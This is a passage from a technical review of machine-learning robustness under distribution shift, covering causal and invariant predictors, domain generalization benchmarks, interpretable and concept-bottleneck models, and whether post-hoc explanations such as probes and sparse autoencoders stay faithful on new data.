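where the noise has a variance of 1. Suppose that $u$ is 0 throughout one state and 4 throughout another. Within each state, $y$ rises by one when $x$ rises by one. But the second state has higher values of $x$ (4 on average, against 0) and lower values of $y$ (−4 against 0), so a line through the pooled data slopes downwards, at −0.6.

In a third state where $u$ is 8, the average person has an $x$ of 8 and a $y$ of −8. The pooled line predicts −5.6 for this person. A line with the correct causal slope of 1, drawn through the middle of the training data, predicts 4. The wrong slope predicts better because it partly captures the effect of $u$. A feature that reflects $u$ without affecting $y$ would help even more, which is one reason adding non-causal features can improve accuracy in new domains. In a similar simulation by Reddy and colleagues,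 IRM also got the direction of the effect wrong.

They then compared feature groups on real tabular data, using the groups Nastl and Hardt had defined. The figures are average accuracy (%) in the new domains, except in the last column.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All | All, training domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 85.2 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 83.6 |
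| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 71.2 |

The trees' shift gap is −11.3 points with causal features and −8.2 with all features. The neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with the full set. IRM's low scores may partly reflect its settings, since the scores are averages over five randomly chosen settings rather than results from tuned models.

Reddy and colleagues also present a theorem that favours learning separate relations for each domain. It equates the information that predictions carry about the target with the information that the features carry within each domain, minus whatever the predictions fail to use. This can't be true in general. If the domain almost determines a feature and the feature almost determines the target, the feature predicts very well across domains but adds almost nothing within one. Their measurements of concept shift are doubtful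 too. A yes-or-no target contains at most one bit of information, so concept shift can't exceed one bit either, but their estimates are close to 2 for seven of eight datasets. The argument about hidden confounders doesn't depend on the theorem or these estimates.

The group's slides for ICLR 2026, *When Shifts Happen*, cite the theorem from *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*. They also give newer averages, in which IRM scores 65.5 per cent in new domains and an ordinary neural network scores 80.9 per cent.

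### Benchmarks that cannot show a benefit

Causal predictors can outperform other models under distribution shift only if the shift makes relying on non-causal features harmful, and most benchmarks may not include such a shift. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in the new one, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern is a warning sign that a benchmark may not test for reliance on spurious features. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance and show that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked show the pattern.

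In the example with $s$, a benchmark on which $s$ stays between 0.5 and 1 will always favour the model that uses $r$, however badly that model would do at $s = -1$. Salaudeen and colleagues list a few datasets that do meet their conditions, and suggest looking for events that acted as natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

Average accuracy can also hide the harm from spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which more accurate models did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Groups that large, whose members also have similar content, are hard to attribute to chance, even though a search of this kind is likely to find something.

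These findings weaken the evidence against causal predictors but don't show that such predictors hold up better. Any model that ignores spurious correlations has an advantage on a benchmark built to reverse them, so the benchmark's practical relevance depends on how often such reversals happen. If they are rare, the benchmarks that Salaudeen and colleagues criticise may represent ordinary use quite well. An organisation that fears a rare but disastrous reversal still has reason to care about the worst case.

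Domain generalization methods may not work well even when a spurious correlation reverses strongly. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added spurious correlations to medical data and reversed them in the test data. The methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the correlation was so extreme that ordinary models did worse than chance, and even then they did much worse than a model trained without the correlation.

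### Image benchmarks

Work on images has produced a similar record. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, which compares methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods, each time holding out one domain for the test. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. How they chose each method's settings mattered more:

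| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven, ordinary | All seven, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| The new domain itself | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM does well on the dataset designed for it only if researchers can tune it with data from the new domain. In practice they would not have that data, and if they did, they could train on it.

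Colored MNIST is also the only one of the seven datasets in which the relation between image and label changes across domains. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and a picture of a dog has the same label in all four. The other six datasets test whether a network stays accurate when the style of the images changes, which is a different problem from a correlation that reverses.

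Later results are largely similar. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, report that conventional methods still don't consistently beat ordinary training, but that combining several networks, or averaging one network's weights during training, helps considerably. They suggest that forcing a network to ignore differences between a few training domains can also make it discard information about the real causes. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8 per cent for ordinary training, 81.1 for IRM and 87.3 for the best method. That method divides the work among specialised subnetworks, so its lead may come from the architecture rather than from invariance. Ordinary training had already reached 85.7 per cent on PACS in DomainBed six years earlier.

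The standard datasets are becoming less informative. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that their domains are not well separated, and that CLIP, a network trained on a huge collection of captioned images, already does well on them without further training. CLIP may have seen similar images, or even the same ones, during its training, so a domain such as sketches may not be new to it. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that methods that excel on artificial tasks still lose much of their accuracy on WILDS, a benchmark of real-world data that includes satellite images and tissue samples.

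### Learned causal variables

The results from Nastl and Hardt and from IRM don't directly test causal representation learning. Nastl and Hardt picked their causes by hand, and IRM isn't guaranteed to learn a representation that separates the causes. Researchers rarely know the true variables behind real data, so *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* proposes using accuracy in new domains as an indirect test, provided that non-causal correlations reverse or become much weaker there.

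The closest positive evidence comes from methods that use a causal graph to decide what a network should ignore. In *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo divide the graphs that researchers commonly assume into those for which ordinary training already finds stable features and those for which it doesn't. They propose an extra training penalty for the second group. Nastl and Hardt call results by Salaudeen and Koyejo promising on photographs of wild animals and on a version of PACS with an added spurious correlation.

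Passing such a test would not show that a method had recovered each cause separately, because a model can often predict just as well from mixtures of the causes.

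## Do interpretable models hold up under distribution shift?

People who expect interpretable models to cope better with new data may mean that these models lose less accuracy, which researchers can test by comparing shift gaps. Or they may mean that someone who reads the model can foresee failures and fix them before anyone is harmed. The best-known evidence for such foresight comes from the pneumonia records, where a model learned to treat asthma as protective.

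### Reading the pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor.) But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients. A less accurate system had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the networks had presumably learned it too. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed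 fixing.

The asthma rule held in the records only because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, so it would fail if a hospital used it to send them home. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the same model works well for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the usual care. For them, the relation between asthma and death hasn't changed.

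Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained an additive model with surfaces for ten pairs of inputs. Its AUC of 0.86 was slightly better than that of a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. It also learned that asthma lowers risk, but as a separate term that an expert can delete or redraw. Suppose a patient's other terms and the baseline add up to −2.2, and the asthma term is −0.5. The logistic formula then gives these risks:

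| Asthma term | Total score | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| As learned, −0.5 | −2.7 | 6% |
| Deleted | −2.2 | 10% |
| Redrawn as +0.5 | −1.7 | 15% |

Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged.

The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients received earlier or more aggressive care as well. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana noted that the rule-based system of the 1990s had learned nothing about chest pain or heart disease, so the researchers recognised those patterns only when they saw the additive model. This is strong evidence that reading a model can reveal dangers that nobody was looking for.

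### What editing cannot fix

Deleting the asthma term makes the model treat patients with asthma as average, although their risk without hospital care is much higher. To redraw the term, an expert needs to know how much higher, but the records contain little information about that because these patients usually got intensive care. Withholding that care to find out would be unethical. The hospital can't check the repair against its old records either. Patients with asthma died less often in them, so a repaired model would probably look less accurate than the original.

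Experts are also likely to notice only the patterns that contradict what they know. If good treatment had halved the extra risk from some other disease without reversing it, the curve would still show higher risk, and nobody would question it. Even the researchers are unsure how to explain some curves. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though the second jump could also be an artefact. If doctors' habits cause the second jump, it may not occur at a hospital with different habits.

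A reader could predict one failure from the heart-rate curve. For 91 per cent of patients the recorded rate is zero, meaning that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered everyone's true heart rate, most of its patients would therefore fall in a range where the curve is not based on any data.

Removing a feature and retraining the model does not fully fix the problem, because other features, such as wheezing, could take over part of asthma's effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves change when correlated features enter or leave the model. Large models are also harder to inspect. They trained an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, but discussed only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

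### Transparent and opaque models on new tables

The additive readmission model is also a mild test of accuracy over time. The researchers trained it on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 patients from the same hospital in 2013. Its AUC was 0.783, almost the same as the best black box's, an ensemble of boosted trees. Without scores for held-out patients from the earlier years, we can't tell which model lost more accuracy.

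Direct comparisons of that loss are rare. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests its 16 interpretable methods on shifted data but doesn't include black boxes. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) write that whether interpretable models generalise differently from black boxes "remains largely unanswered" for tabular data. They compared their own additive model with LightGBM, a strong boosted-tree method, on 40 regression datasets. For each dataset, a search algorithm held out a connected region from the middle of the data for testing, looking for one that models trained on the rest would predict poorly.

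The additive model lost significantly less accuracy in the missing regions (p = 0.006). One likely reason is that it uses smooth curves. Suppose a house's price rises steadily with its size, and the training data contain no houses between 100 and 150 square metres. A decision tree has to put a step somewhere in the gap. If the step is at 125, the tree predicts the same price for a house of 120 square metres as for one of 100. A smooth curve can follow the steady rise across the gap. Neither method can predict a bump in prices inside the gap.

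This is good evidence for one kind of shift, in which the inputs are new but their relation to the target stays the same. The experiment did not cover cases like asthma, where the relation changes. Its only black box was built from trees, which are especially prone to steps, so a neural network might have lost less. The additive model also has terms for every pair of inputs, which makes it much harder to read than a simple set of curves.

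### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on images with an artificial spurious correlation. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each of the 200 species had its own type of background, so robins might always appear against the sky. For the test images, they reshuffled the backgrounds among the species. The table gives the percentage of birds that each model misclassified, both in this test and when trained and tested on the original photographs.

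| Model | Original photographs | Changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Bottleneck, independent training | 24.0 | 48.2 |

The bottleneck models were less accurate than the standard network on ordinary photographs but much more accurate on photographs with changed backgrounds, where they still misclassified almost half the birds. Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement to several species sharing each concept. If 50 species have black wings, black wings appear against 50 kinds of background in training, so no single background predicts black wings well. But the background predicts the species perfectly in the training data, and the standard network learns to use it.

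The advantage depends on the list of concepts, and Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary list may not help. In *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of bottleneck with an opaque linear classifier on the features of the same large pre-trained network, and found that the bottlenecks did worse in some cases. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, and the usual link between bird and background changes in the test data. The table shows accuracy (%), averaged over the classes, before and after each shift.

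| Shift | Opaque classifier | General concept list | Concepts from GPT-3 | Concepts learned from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97 → 54 | 98 → 32 | 99 → 46 | 99 → 45 |
| Other changed surroundings | 97 → 80 | 98 → 84 | 98 → 84 | 97 → 91 |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 92 → 94 | 89 → 90 | 94 → 92 | 97 → 95 |
| Noise, blur and similar damage | 93 → 84 | 93 → 83 | 95 → 81 | 96 → 90 |

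No kind of model is consistently more robust. On Waterbirds, all three concept bottleneck models did worse than guessing. Choi and colleagues found that one of their models had no concepts for the birds themselves, so it had to classify them by their surroundings. Anyone who read its list of concepts could have predicted this failure, but the bottleneck caused it by leaving out the information about the birds.

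### Leakage poisoning

When the list of concepts is incomplete, many designers add a side channel that carries unlabelled information past the concepts. This improves accuracy on familiar data. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), a plain bottleneck with only a quarter of the bird concepts classified 56 per cent of birds correctly, and a concept embedding model classified 74 per cent correctly. The embedding model represents each concept by many numbers computed from the image, which can hold information beyond the concept itself.

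On unfamiliar images, the extra information can become misleading, and users can't correct it. Suppose the side channel of the goldfinch model adds $r$ points to the score. Once the birdwatcher has corrected every concept, the score is

$$s = -3 + 4 + 2 + r = 3 + r$$

If $r$ is 1 for a clear photograph of a goldfinch, the model gives a probability of 98 per cent. If noise in the photograph changes $r$ to −6, the probability falls to 5 per cent, and the birdwatcher has nothing left to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

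The test changed up to a tenth of the colour values in each bird photograph to the maximum or minimum. The models had the full list of 112 concepts. The figures are accuracy (%) as users correct randomly chosen groups of concepts.

| Groups corrected | Plain, clean | Plain, noisy | Side channel, clean | Side channel, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 14.4 | 71.8 | 4.3 |
| 40% | 90.4 | 77.6 | 80.6 | 18.7 |
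| All | 98.0 | 98.0 | 88.1 | 50.3 |

The plain bottleneck recovers completely because each correction replaces a predicted value with a constant, so after the last correction its final map receives the same numbers for a noisy photograph as for a clean one. The other model's side channel still depends on the noisy pixels.

The recovery to 98 per cent is of limited practical use, because with every concept corrected, the image network contributes nothing to a plain bottleneck's answer. All birds of a species also have the same attributes in this dataset, so the complete list nearly identifies the species, and someone who could supply it could probably identify the bird without the model. Partial correction is more relevant to practice, and the plain bottleneck also did much better on noisy photographs in that case.

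### Turning down the side channel

MixCEM, the design that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, tries to use extra information only when the image looks familiar. It gives each concept two fixed vectors, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent. These are the same for every image. The model then adds an adjustment computed from the image $x$:

$$c_i = \bar{c}_i + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i(x)$$

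Here $\bar{c}_i$ is the fixed vector, $r_i(x)$ is the adjustment and $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present. $H$ is the entropy, which measures uncertainty from 0 to 1:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the model is 99 per cent sure that a bird has a yellow belly, the adjustment keeps 92 per cent of its strength. If it is 60 per cent sure, the adjustment keeps 3 per cent, and the concept is represented almost entirely by its fixed vector. The researchers scaled the adjustment by certainty because concept predictions were noticeably less certain on noisy images.

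Training also prepares the model to work without the adjustments by randomly removing some of them and adding a loss that measures the error when the model has only the fixed vectors and the true concepts. After training, the researchers recalibrate the probabilities to better reflect the model's real uncertainty.

On familiar images, MixCEM's accuracy was at most about two percentage points below that of the best concept-based design in most tests. Its advantage on unfamiliar images was larger:

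- With a quarter of the bird concepts, 5 per cent noise and no corrections, it got 29.7 per cent of birds right, compared with 24.1 per cent for a concept embedding model.
- On images reduced to a quarter of their size, it scored up to 20 points higher than concept embedding models once users had corrected every concept.
- In a task that involved adding digits, the researchers trained on handwriting and tested on photographs of house numbers. With every concept corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points higher than that of a concept embedding model and 3 points higher than that of the closest rival.

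The researchers also compared each model with a classifier that uses only the corrected concepts. A model that does worse than this classifier would do better if it ignored the image. On noisy images, MixCEM usually matched or beat the classifier, except on two datasets with unreliable concept labels. Other designs with side channels often did worse than the classifier.

MixCEM depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. Noise tends to produce such uncertainty, but a familiar background behind the wrong bird may not. Plain bottlenecks did better than MixCEM on Koh and colleagues' changed backgrounds when the list of concepts was complete and no corrections were made. MixCEM did best when the list was incomplete. Corrections also require a person to recognise the concept, which may be impossible in a badly damaged image.

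### Adapting a bottleneck after deployment

Choi and colleagues try to repair a bottleneck automatically. Their method, CONDA, uses unlabelled images from the new domain. Since it has no correct answers, it takes provisional ones from two opaque classifiers built on the same pre-trained network, and uses whichever is more confident about each image. It then makes three changes:

1. It adjusts the concept directions so that the concept scores for each class resemble those in the training data.
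2. It retrains the final weights to match the provisional answers.
3. It adds a few new concepts, with a penalty for overlapping with the old ones.

On Waterbirds, this adaptation raised the accuracy of the bottleneck with the general concept list from 32 to 61 per cent. One of the opaque classifiers that supplied the provisional answers also scored 61 per cent, so the bottleneck may mostly have learned to imitate it. In three other tests, adaptation lowered accuracy, for instance from 95 to 93 per cent on the tissue images. In all three, the bottleneck had been more accurate than both opaque classifiers before it started learning from them.

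Users can inspect the changes, which is an advantage over adapting a black box. Three of the five concepts added for Waterbirds corresponded to feathers, wings and beaks, which the original list had lacked. But land concepts also began to count in favour of "waterbird". Choi and colleagues regard this as a sensible adjustment to the new data, though it is also a new spurious correlation that would cause errors if the backgrounds changed again. Because CONDA updates the model with every batch of images, the weights in use would soon differ from those a regulator had approved.

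People can also edit a bottleneck themselves, as they can with the pneumonia model. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) compares two ways of removing background concepts on Waterbirds. Retraining the final map on bird concepts alone raised the worst groups' scores by 0.06 to 0.13. Deleting the background weights without retraining raised the score for landbirds on water by 0.40, but lowered the score for waterbirds by 0.23 on land and 0.53 on water. The model had relied on water to recognise waterbirds, and the remaining weights were not enough to compensate for losing that cue.

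## Do post-hoc explanations hold up under distribution shift?

An explanation of a bank's neural network may become wrong for new kinds of applicants even if the network keeps working well. Suppose the network refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their yearly income. Nearly everyone in the bank's records earns about $40,000, so the rule "refuse if debts exceed $20,000" reproduces almost all of the network's decisions. If the bank then starts lending to students, the network will refuse one who earns $10,000 and owes $8,000, but the rule will predict approval. The rule fails because it was fitted to records in which income hardly varied.

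Many post-hoc methods have a fitted part like this. A surrogate model learns to copy a network's outputs on a set of examples, a probe learns its weights from labelled activations, and a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from texts researchers fed to the model. Methods that start fresh on each input are less exposed to shift. A gradient has no fitted part, and LIME fits a new linear model for every input. Shapley values fall in between. The usual calculation fills in absent features from stored data, so it would compare the student with employees who have little in common with her.

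### A shift towards the errors

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that a fairly small shift can expose an explanation's errors. Let $P$ be the old data and $A$ a region of inputs where the explanation's average error exceeds the model's by at least $\delta$. Suppose that on the old data as a whole, their average errors differ by at most $\varepsilon$. In the new data, a share $\lambda$ of cases comes from the region and the rest follows the old pattern:

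$$\tilde{P} = (1-\lambda)\,P + \lambda\,P(\cdot \mid A)$$

On these new data,

$$\text{error of explanation} - \text{error of model} \;\ge\; \lambda\delta - \varepsilon$$

Li's theorem compares the explanation with a "ground-truth model", but the arithmetic also works if we treat a black box's outputs as the right answers and count disagreements. Suppose an explanation is always wrong in a region that holds 1 per cent of the old data and always right elsewhere, so that it agrees with the black box 99 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of the new cases come from that region, the rate of disagreement becomes

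$$0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.307$$

The theorem guarantees at least $0.3 \times 1 - 0.01 = 0.29$. An explanation that used to misdescribe 1 decision in 100 now misdescribes at least 29 in 100, although neither the explanation nor the model has changed.

Li writes that the shift leaves the ground-truth model unchanged, but the theorem's proof only shows that the model's average error changes by at most $\lambda B$, where $B$ is the largest possible error on one case. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and errors between 0 and 1, the model's error rate could rise by up to 30 percentage points.

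The result also depends on the shift putting more data in the region where the explanation disagrees with the model. If the new data avoided that region, agreement would rise to 100 per cent. But the unfavourable case is plausible, because a fitted explanation is likely to be wrong about kinds of input that were rare in the data used to fit it, and a bank that enters a new market will see more of those inputs.

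Li concludes that every explanation simpler than its model must fail on some distribution. That follows only if every simplification is wrong for some input. But the "gap" description of the three-unit network was simpler than the network and still exact, so no shift in the distribution of that network's inputs can make it fail.

As a remedy, Li proposes to have language models write many explanations and combine them. Different explanations may be wrong in different places, so a combination could well have fewer errors. But it is still a simplification, and the theorem still applies wherever it has a region of errors. Li also defines faithfulness as closeness to the true relations in the data, so a combination could be faithful in this sense and still misdescribe the particular network a bank uses.

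### Simplified copies of a network

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how a simplified network's behavior differs from the original's on new data. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The networks had to predict a closing bracket whose opening bracket came at least ten positions earlier. To do so, the second layer compares vectors from different positions to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

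Researchers often try to understand a neural network layer by keeping only the directions along which its vectors vary most. Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training sequences to find these directions, then removed all the others. With four directions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100 per cent of the time on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably, so anyone studying the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

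A different simplification had the opposite effect. The researchers made the second layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75 per cent right and the simplified version did slightly better. A person studying the simplified version would therefore have overestimated the original network's accuracy on those sequences.

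Discarding directions that vary little on familiar data can lose much more of the variation on new data. Suppose a network uses two internal numbers, with variances of 100 and 1 on familiar data. Keeping only the first preserves 99 per cent of the variation. If the variance of the second rises to 100 on new data, keeping only the first preserves just half, even though the network used both numbers all along. In the bracket networks, the simplified vectors seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. That was enough for familiar patterns, but unfamiliar ones required finer distinctions.

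The researchers also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified versions agreed with it less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest for a head that appears to copy words from earlier in the text. For repeated words, simplifying this head reduced agreement to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because other clues in human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next.

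These networks are far smaller than a modern language model. Friedman and colleagues suggest that choosing the directions from more varied data might narrow some of the gaps, though features that vary little could still be left out. Interventions don't fully solve the problem either. Joshi and colleagues point to circuits that proved brittle when the data shifted, even though removing them had suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts.

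### Sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar text

Some researchers expected sparse autoencoders to help classifiers handle new data, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should have less room to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

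A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but did worse than the linear probe on the new ones.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations to see what the dictionary had lost. The table shows how much lower the AUC of these probes was than that of probes trained on the original activations.

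| Autoencoder | Loss on familiar prompts | Loss on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The information missing from the original dictionary caused little loss on familiar prompts but about 27 times as much on new ones, so a check on familiar data would have missed nearly all of the loss.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency across eight tasks. Both kinds of probe were trained on ordinary examples and tested on altered ones, such as translated text or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. The autoencoder probes often performed worse than plain logistic regression on the raw activations.

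One task was to detect the phrase "living room". An autoencoder feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active in English and inactive in French. They also had a language model rank eight features by relevance and removed those that looked spurious. On two tasks, this raised the AUC on new data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it, so most of the drop came from relevant features that did not generalize.

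These experiments test whether the features make good classifiers, not whether they describe the model faithfully. The model may use a separate direction for the English phrase, in which case the feature is accurate and only its label is too broad. But an auditor who relied on the label would conclude from a French conversation about a living room that the model had not represented one.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn the right ones. The autoencoder may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case using few features gives no protection against them. The team became less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should perform best in this comparison. This experiment and similar results elsewhere led them to give basic research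 on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The linear probe's results are encouraging for post-hoc methods, because the probe was also trained on activations from an already trained model and still worked on jailbreaks absent from its training data. But it is meant to do less than a dictionary, since it only detects harmful requests.

### Realigning the dictionary

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a geometric reason why dictionaries fail on new data. A model's activations concentrate along a limited number of directions, and a dictionary trained on them learns to cover those directions. On new text, the activations may lie along directions that the dictionary doesn't cover.

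They call the mismatch the faithfulness gap:

$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}}\|$$

Here $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ keeps the part of an activation vector along the strongest directions in the new data, and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ keeps the part along the main directions of the dictionary. The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, with an average squared size of 100 along the strongest direction in the new data and 1 along the other. A dictionary with one direction misses about 1 per cent of the total squared size if that direction matches the strongest one. If it is 30 degrees off, $\Delta$ is $\sqrt{2}\sin 30° = 0.71$, and the dictionary misses $100 \sin^2 30° + \cos^2 30° = 25.75$ out of 101, or about 25 per cent.

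For a dictionary that matched the old data, Lim and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta \le \frac{2}{\gamma}\,\|M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}\|$$

where $M$ contains the average products of pairs of activations and $\gamma$ measures how clearly the strongest directions stood out in the old data. This is an upper limit, so a large shift need not open a large gap. In a small test network, however, the gap and the reconstruction error both grew steadily as the researchers increased the shift.

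The method adapts a dictionary by first rotating it towards the directions in the new data, then adjusting each direction to rebuild the new activations more accurately. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors and took less than three seconds on each of two small language models.

The table shows results for GPT-2, an early language model, on prompts designed to make it hallucinate. The explainer was a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. The last column shows how far the model's score for its answer drops when the researchers remove the 32 features the explainer ranks highest. A larger drop suggests that the explainer identified features that matter.

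| Dictionary | Gap | Drop after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Adjusted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and adjusted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

The full method closed most of the gap and found more influential features. Rotation alone closed the gap completely but made the explanation much worse. The "faithfulness gap" measures whether a dictionary covers the right directions, and a dictionary can do that with features that have the wrong effects, so the gap doesn't measure faithfulness in the usual sense.

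The gains were also much smaller on Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, where the drop after removal rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. The method doesn't change which features are active on a given text, or how strongly, so it could not repair the "living room" feature, which would still not activate on French text. It does change each feature's direction, which may also change the feature's effect on the output, so researchers would have to recheck the old labels.

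### Finding accidental patterns

Explanations can also help before the data change, by exposing patterns that are likely to fail later. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. In their data, some harmless prompts were questions, but every harmful prompt was an instruction. They removed this and other differences in format before the final comparison. The autoencoder therefore contributed to the linear probe's excellent results, because the probe might otherwise have learned those accidental differences.

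Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of texts written by people or by ChatGPT. One feature separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. In another dataset, a feature for strings of numbers helped identify headlines from Barack Obama's presidency.

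The punctuation discovery did not require an autoencoder. The researchers also ran an ordinary linear classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found their own accidental patterns by simpler means, given more time. The practical advantage of a dictionary is that it breaks a classifier into parts that people can inspect one by one, often with descriptions already attached.

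These are real discoveries of cues nobody was looking for, but they don't show how many other cues the researchers missed. To measure that, somebody has to plant a cue and count how many people find it without being told. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with snow behind wolves, but snow is easy to recognise once an explanation highlights it. Subtler cues might be much harder to find.

### Attributions as a warning

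A change in a model's explanations can itself be useful evidence that the data have changed. A bank may wait years to learn which new borrowers default, but it can calculate attributions on the day they apply. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, turn this into a detector:

1. Calculate Shapley values for held-out cases from the old data and for the new cases.
2. Train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their Shapley values alone.
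3. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the features contribute to the model's output much as before. If it is clearly higher, the classifier's weights show which contributions have changed.

Attributions can change even if the distribution of predictions looks the same. For example, a model might add two independent features, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, each uniformly distributed over its own range, and the features then swap ranges. Because the model is additive, each feature's Shapley value is its value minus its average before the swap.

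| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| $x_2$ | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Prediction | 1 to 3, average 2 | 1 to 3, average 2 |
| Attribution to $x_1$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Attribution to $x_2$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

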